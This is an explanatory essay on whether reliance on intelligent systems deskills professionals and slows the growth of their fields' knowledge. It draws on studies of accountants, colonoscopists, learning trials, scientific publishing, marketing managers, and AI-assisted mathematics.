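Some accountants in this case lost their knowledge and others never fully acquired it, although Sutton and colleagues present the case as one of experts who lost their knowledge. An accountant the researchers call Sue had extensive experience with fixed assets before she relied on the program. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time it began using the program, and they never learned the finer points as well as Sue had. When the program disappeared, management discovered both problems at once and could not easily tell them apart.

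#### The feedback loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four feedback loops. A balancing loop reduces the original problem, which in this case is the burden of a difficult task. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change that started it.

| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness (balancing) | The task is a burden, so people pay attention to it, become more skilled and eventually find it easier. |
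| Reliance (balancing) | The task is a burden, so people leave it to the program and find it easier at once. |
| Individual skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance makes people complacent, so they pay less attention and lose skill. The task becomes harder to do by hand, which increases reliance. |
| Organizational skill erosion (reinforcing) | Reliance improves the firm's results, so managers stop enforcing training. People pay less attention and lose skill. |

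Some invented figures illustrate the third loop. In the first year, an accountant needs four hours to prepare a client's report by hand and half an hour with the program, so doing one by hand for practice takes an extra three and a half hours. After five years without practice, the same report takes ten hours by hand, and practice takes an extra nine and a half. Giving up the program therefore adds more time to each report the longer the accountant has relied on it.

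The loss of skill also stays hidden while the program works, because a skilled accountant and an unskilled one submit the same correct report. The managers who decided to replace the program did not fully know how much their staff depended on it, so their plan left out one of the main drawbacks of replacing it.

The case is limited as evidence because nobody measured the accountants' skills in 2008 or 2015, so it relies on what people remembered. Even a fully skilled team would have found the change unpleasant, because it brought back many hours of manual work. But extra work alone does not explain why accountants no longer knew that they had to record the differences.

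The case also raises doubts about TTD2's treatment of opaque systems. This program could provide explanations, but the accountants still lost their skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the explanations even encouraged reliance, because people felt reassured that they could look things up if needed.

The firm may still have been right to buy the program. It produced accurate reports for seven years and saved a lot of time, and the accountants recovered much of what they had lost within about two years. The study gives no figures for comparing these benefits with the harm from the disruption.

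### Doctors who worked without AI again

Better measurements come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at several centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* gives the later figure as 22.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 25%.

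This looks like the loss of skill that proposition 7 predicts, in working professionals and in an important skill. However, the study compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. For example, if doctors began to save the AI for patients with a higher risk of cancer, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study also had no group of doctors who worked without AI throughout, so it lacks the second half of the comparison in the formula at the start of this section.

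In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
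|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but they were seeing different patients by then. Among other differences, far fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and doctors found fewer polyps in patients with that disease. After adjusting for such differences, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the third in either group.

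The experienced doctors' result is reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the change in their odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. In the Polish study, the odds fell by about 27%, just outside this range, though the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors had also performed only about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, and it had not helped them find more polyps. They may never have relied on it much, and TTD does not predict deskilling in people who do not rely on a system.

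AI may have held the inexperienced doctors back even though their unaided performance did not change. They had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies in their careers, so one might expect them to improve with practice. The study had no group of similar doctors working without AI to show whether they would have improved over the same period. But Pedersen and colleagues found no significant improvement with time in the study, which makes it less likely that AI held the doctors back.

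Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally. With so few doctors, one unusually able trainee could account for much of the difference.

### Randomized trials of learning with AI

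Randomized trials solve the comparison problem because the groups should be about equally skilled at the start. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one that Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran with about a thousand high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken alone. A third group, which used a version that gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on the practice problems than students without AI and not detectably worse on the exam.

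*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a trial in which 585 adults solved fraction problems. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% in the control group. The participants are unlikely to have forgotten fractions after such brief help, especially since all of them had solved at least one simple problem beforehand. The AI group also skipped somewhat more problems, although this difference was not statistically significant overall. Some of the deficit may therefore be because people were less willing to struggle with a problem, which proposition 7 does not cover. If this lasted, it could still reduce skill, since people who give up early get less practice.

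A trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) is closer to professional work. Programmers had to use an unfamiliar code library, and those with access to AI mastered it less well. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that how they used the AI seemed to affect how much they learned.

Other experiments found no harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which people completed a task with or without AI and then a follow-up exercise alone. Less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on the follow-up than those who had not, while the difference among more educated participants was only 0.07 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The follow-up came immediately after the task and did not require applying the same skills to a new problem, so participants may have carried over some information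 without learning a skill. An experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI improved performance while people had it, with no detectable gain or loss afterwards.

It matters whether people choose the help themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for AI help solved 3.42 items a minute, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who had not. However, weaker puzzle solvers may have been more likely to ask. The comparison is more useful as a warning to employers than as evidence that AI reduces skill, because people's speed with the AI was a poor guide to their speed without it.

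The largest gain came from a 2026 trial in which the AI did not do the task but evaluated and guided 968 people as they practised responding to others with empathy. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person above about 84% of the original group. This result and the result for hints suggest that people learn when they still have to do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that the trials do not prove this explanation, because the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of software but did not control how hard people thought.

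Nearly all these trials are about learning, and most lasted a session or a school term, so they provide little evidence about experts who stop practising for years. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) review the research in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* and conclude that nobody has yet established a persistent decline in people's abilities after they stop using generative AI.

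### Learning beside a prediction system

Bauer and colleagues wanted to know whether employees would fail to learn if a machine made predictions for them. They recruited 291 people in Britain online and paid them according to their results. None had any experience of the task, so any skill had to develop during the experiment.

Participants made 60 investment decisions in 12 blocks of five. Each time, they saw the opinions of four fictitious experts on whether the market was high or low. Some experts were more reliable than others, depending on the state of the economy, and participants could learn the pattern from feedback. For the first six blocks, half the participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the model without warning.

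| Group | Best choices, blocks 1–6 | Best choices, blocks 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Predictions in blocks 1–6 only | 71.7% | 61.9% |

The predictions clearly helped while people had them. People who lost them then did worse than those who had never had them, but they had still learned something. People who never had predictions chose correctly 55.6% of the time in their first block and 66.1% in their seventh, while those who had just lost them started at 61.3%. If both groups began with the same ability, the people who lost the predictions had learned a little over half as much, 5.7 percentage points instead of 10.5. They then caught up enough that the groups no longer differed significantly by the last block.

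One clue about the cause comes from the 12% of people with predictions whose first prediction happened to be wrong. They overruled the model more often afterwards, and once they no longer had it, they chose correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the rest of the group. Bauer and colleagues conclude that reminding people of a system's mistakes could protect their learning. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 12% were about 18 people and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

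A skill that takes half an hour to learn is easy to recover, but the accountants in the earlier case needed about two years. An auditor who spent ten years filling in screens might have no senior colleague left to learn from.

### Systems that teach while people work

If novices fail to learn because the system hides how an expert thinks, designers could try to make the system show that thinking. TTD2 predicts that novices build better knowledge structures when a system shows them the patterns that connect the parts of a problem.

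One approach is to arrange information on the screen in the groups that experts use, as Rose, Rose and McKay (2007) did in work described by Sutton and colleagues (2018). For example, an ordinary audit program might list controls in the order of the firm's manual, while an expert-like version could put everything about access to the goods in one place, everything about the records in another, and show which people appear in both. Novices in the study who used an expert-like layout came to organize the information more as experts do, without consciously trying to, though the task involved fairly few pieces of information.

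Another approach is to teach users by explaining the system's advice. Sutton and colleagues say such attempts go back more than thirty years and had only modest success. One reason may be that users had to look for the explanations, which the accountants in the fixed-asset case hardly ever did.

Arnold and colleagues combined the two approaches in an experiment with 67 novice accounting professionals. Over a three-day training course, the participants worked through six steadily harder cases, which the researchers had re-created from real client cases with documents and acted interviews. Each participant used one of four versions of a system that helped with the decisions. The screen layout was either ordinary or based on experts' knowledge, and explanations appeared either automatically or only when a user asked. The explanations became more advanced as users gained experience, because beginners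 need definitions and examples before advice on how to apply them.

To see what people have learned, researchers in this field typically ask them how closely pairs of concepts are related and turn the answers into a network. A simple way to compare a novice's network with an expert's is to divide the number of links they share by the number that appear in either. If the expert's network has 10 links, the novice's has 12 and they share 4, the score is 4 / (10 + 12 − 4), or 0.22. If the novice's network later has 11 links and shares 7 with the expert's, the score rises to 7 / (10 + 11 − 7), or 0.50.

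Both the expert-like layout and the automatic explanations moved novices' knowledge significantly closer to that of experts. The participants learned while completing cases, without stopping to study, which suggests that firms don't have to slow their software down for people to learn from it.

But all the participants used a system, so the experiment compared good designs with ordinary ones. It can't show whether novices with the best version learned as much as they would have by doing the work themselves. A network that resembles an expert's is also only an indirect sign that someone will decide well alone. And the participants were on a training course, so they had no audits to deliver to clients on a deadline. Four years later, in the TTD2 paper, Sutton and colleagues still describe the success of such designs as limited.

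In a stronger test, one group of new auditors would use the teaching version for a year, a second group would use the ordinary version and a third would use no system. All of them would then assess the same unfamiliar client by hand. The firm would have to accept slower work from the third group, which may be why nobody has reported such a test.

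## Whether a profession's knowledge stops growing

Proposition 8 predicts that broad, long-term use of an intelligent system in a field is associated with slower growth of the field's knowledge. It concerns the discovery of new knowledge, unlike proposition 7, which concerns deskilling. Suppose warehouse managers invent a way to inflate stock counts that no audit manual describes. Somebody has to notice it, work out how it operates and persuade other auditors to look for it. This may take much longer if all auditors follow software that checks only for known methods.

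Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that this proposition is even harder to test than the one on deskilling, and they defend it mainly with conceptual arguments.

### The argument step by step

1. A profession's knowledge grows when many experts share and debate different ideas.
2. A widely used system teaches them all the same methods, so they have fewer different ideas to debate.
3. Experts who have lost skills, or never gained them, have less to contribute.
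4. The system does not make up for this loss, because it automates existing work and discovers nothing new.

The 1998 theory's claim that debate drives growth is plausible, but debate also needs some agreement. Auditors who share a method can check each other's work and improve it.

The number of systems a profession uses partly determines whether everyone learns the same methods. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that systems trained on local or specialized data reliably improve what people learn, but replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. By this reasoning, four audit firms that use different systems are safer than four that all use the same AI model.

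The evidence that professionals lose skills is mixed, and a decline in average skill might not slow discovery much if a few outstanding people make most of the advances. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, call such people "masters", who experiment beyond ordinary expertise and sometimes reshape a field. But masters begin as novices, and Rousse and Scapini warn that AI may erode the entry-level jobs in which novices develop judgement. Sutton and colleagues predicted in 2018 that inhibiting expertise would "almost certainly" reduce innovation in the long run.

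### How shared knowledge could shrink

People can also contribute less to a profession's knowledge without losing any skill. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions, because people ask AI tools instead. A programmer may get an equally good answer from a chatbot, but other programmers cannot read it.

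*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a general argument with a model, which it illustrates with a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis. The effort helps the patient and adds a little to what all physicians know. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the physician has less reason to make the effort, and in the basic model the AI adds nothing to physicians' shared knowledge.

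Suppose auditors add 100 useful lessons a year to their shared knowledge, while 5% of the existing lessons go out of date each year. The stock settles at 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 lessons. If auditors make less effort and add only 60 a year, it eventually falls to 1,200. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, shared knowledge can disappear completely, because people with less of it gain less from their own effort and so make even less effort.

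This collapse happens only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their effort in response. Better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely. If AI can produce some new knowledge but can't fully replace human effort, shared knowledge can still decline, though it doesn't disappear.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out overlapping generations, in which older people pass on what they know. In an audit firm, one such person is the senior who warns juniors about reviewers who report to the warehouse manager. The next generation of seniors will offer less protection if they have never done the work by hand.

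### Does AI narrow the range of ideas?

Science offers better data on this question than auditing, because scientists publish their ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers in medicine and five natural sciences. The latest version of the study covers 1980 to 2025. A language model identified about 311,000 papers that used AI. Another model placed each paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar topics close together. The researchers then measured how wide an area a sample of papers covered.

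Samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than samples of other papers. This seems to be mainly because AI is most useful where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it work on the same topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Such citations are a rough measure of debate, and the lower rate fits the concern in the theory that experts will stop exchanging ideas.

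However, Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total. The narrower range of AI papers makes science as a whole narrower only if AI work replaces work on other topics. The researchers also say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data come from before generative AI, though the early results for generative AI look similar.

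The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) found that between 2010 and 2025 research teams grew and individual papers covered a narrower range of topics, but papers continued to cite a wide range of sources. Scientists may therefore still be reading widely even though they are writing about fewer topics.

As evidence from outside science, Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more similar to one another than essays written without it. This similarity matters little if the writers still think differently, but the theory predicts problems for the growth of a profession's knowledge when its members all start from the same draft.

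### Marketing managers and "Big Data"

Sutton and colleagues (2018) cite one study as evidence that data analytics made marketing managers less creative. That study, *Too much of a good thing?* (Wortmann, Fischer and Reinecke, 2015), was a conference poster with preliminary results from 40 managers. The researchers suspected that analytics would inhibit creativity but had not yet measured creativity.

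Wortmann (2019), in *Promises and Perils on the Frontier of Big Data Usage*, reported larger experiments. In one, 274 marketing managers judged a proposal for decorated tea boxes, each with a song that lasted as long as the tea took to brew. All the managers read the same product description, but Wortmann told some that the idea came from colleagues' practical experience, others that it came from market research, and others that it came from "Big Data", which meant algorithms applied to sales records, social media posts and other large sources.

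| Stated source of the idea | Rejected it | Accepted it with changes | Accepted it fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical experience | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| Market research | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| Big Data | 11% | 40% | 49% |

The label alone made managers more willing to accept the idea. A second experiment with 94 managers had a similar result. In both experiments, the effect was statistically clear only among top managers, which fits poorly with the theory's prediction that the least experienced people rely most. Top managers in the second experiment also found Big Data more credible than lower-level managers did.

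These experiments show that the managers relied on a source, but Wortmann did not score their creativity. The managers also did not use an analytics system or have to come up with ideas of their own. The results still suggest one way innovation could suffer. Analytics systems use data on past customers, so if managers at many companies stop questioning the output, the companies may all launch products similar to those that sold before. To test this, researchers would have to compare the products of companies that rely on analytics with those of companies that do not.

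### What TTD2 adds

TTD2 adds three predictions to proposition 8:

- Debate among people about how to improve a profession will stagnate after prolonged use of intelligent systems.
- The more such systems dominate a profession, the more it will lose its special standing, a process called deprofessionalization.
- Intelligent systems may change a field's knowledge through new techniques and through what people learn by designing them.

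The predictions about debate and new techniques imply opposite effects on the growth of a profession's knowledge. A supporter of TTD2 can therefore point to the lack of debate if growth in auditing knowledge slows, or to new techniques if it speeds up. The prediction about techniques is especially hard to refute because it includes the word "may".

The theory needs a way to predict which effect will prevail. Sutton and colleagues observe that almost all systems in the professions automate current work, while some medical systems search research findings for new relationships and treatments. From this distinction, TTD2 could predict that knowledge will grow more slowly where systems only repeat what experts already do, and faster where systems discover more than is lost when people stop contributing. This version of the theory would be more useful because evidence could show it to be wrong.

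#### Is professional standing worth protecting?

A profession's standing rests on specialized knowledge, licensing, codes of conduct and public trust. Software threatens that standing by letting less qualified staff, or clients themselves, do work that once required a professional. Losing it could indirectly slow the growth of the profession's knowledge if experts leave for other fields or talented students never join.

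In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), Richard and Daniel Susskind argue that this disruption may be good for society. According to Sutton and colleagues, they argue that professional firms limit access to expertise, and that technology can make it affordable for many more people and companies. On this view, the disruption mainly hurts the professionals.

Wider access to a profession's knowledge could outweigh a complete halt in its growth for a long time. Suppose software triples the number of small businesses that get good tax advice, but stops the growth of tax knowledge, which would otherwise have made the advice 2% more valuable each year. The wider access would still provide more benefit each year for about 55 years, because 1.02^55 is roughly 3. The case is weaker in fields where knowledge improves quickly or soon becomes useless. Audit knowledge may go out of date quickly, because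 dishonest managers adapt to whatever auditors check.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a hard case for the theory because AI has discovered a great deal there. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the formal proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A month before the proof, OpenAI released AI-written papers with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

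These results contradict the premise that systems add nothing new. They do not refute proposition 8 itself, which is about long-term use, because mathematicians have had such capable systems only briefly. Sutton and colleagues also define the proposition's subject as *human* knowledge. A proof that a computer has checked but nobody understands adds to the field's results but little to what people know.

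Some of the value of a proof depends on people learning from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in October 2026 that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the 372 papers, they could use them to do many new things, some of them practical.

Theoretical computer scientists already face this problem. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. The committee feared that some authors would give talks without being able to answer basic questions about their own papers, and it expected more submissions than its members could properly discuss. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

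The STOC committee allowed authors to use AI but limited each of them to five submissions and required a video for every paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear in person for about 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main ideas, the difficulties and why the result matters. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The committee calls its new policies experiments. The video rule encourages at least one person to understand each result, but the videos stay private, so they do little to spread that understanding.

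Human understanding may still be growing even if the committee's concern is justified. Suppose a field used to produce 100 results a year, and people understood 90 of them well enough to build on. If AI raises the number of results to 400 and people understand 30% of them, they understand 120, more than before, even though no one understands most of the results. If they understand only 20%, the number falls to 80. The outcome depends on how quickly people can learn from AI's work, which AI may speed up by explaining its proofs.

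### What would count as stagnation?

Counting publications would be misleading. In the study by Hao and colleagues, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, although AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. It is more informative to measure results and human understanding separately:

| Field | Growth in results | Growth in human understanding |
|---|---|---|
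| Auditing | New procedures catch errors and fraud that older ones missed | More auditors can explain why a procedure works and when it would fail |
| Medicine | New treatments help patients in clinical trials | More doctors and researchers can explain how a treatment works and whom it will not help |
| Mathematics | Computers or experts verify new proofs | More mathematicians can explain a proof and use its ideas elsewhere |

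Auditors need human understanding more than mathematicians do in one respect. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody follows it, but nothing comparable can confirm that a client's accounts are honest. Suppose AI discovers that deliveries clustered just before a stock count are a sign of fraud. Auditors who know only this pattern will miss the fraud once managers spread their deliveries out. Someone who understands that the managers are borrowing stock to pass the count can look for goods that leave the warehouse afterwards.

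As with deskilling, a fair test needs a comparison group without the systems. Researchers could compare medical specialties that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, but the specialties also differ in funding and in how hard their remaining problems are. Comparing audit firms has another drawback, because a firm without AI can copy a procedure that a firm with AI invented.

An audit regulator could at least track both the profession's results and its members' understanding over time. For each new type of fraud, it could record how long firms took to begin checking for it and whether an auditor or a system noticed it first. Every few years, it could ask a random sample of auditors to explain, without their software, how a recent procedure works and give a case where it would fail. If firms began checking for new frauds sooner but fewer auditors could explain the procedures, the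 profession's results would be improving without a growth in understanding.
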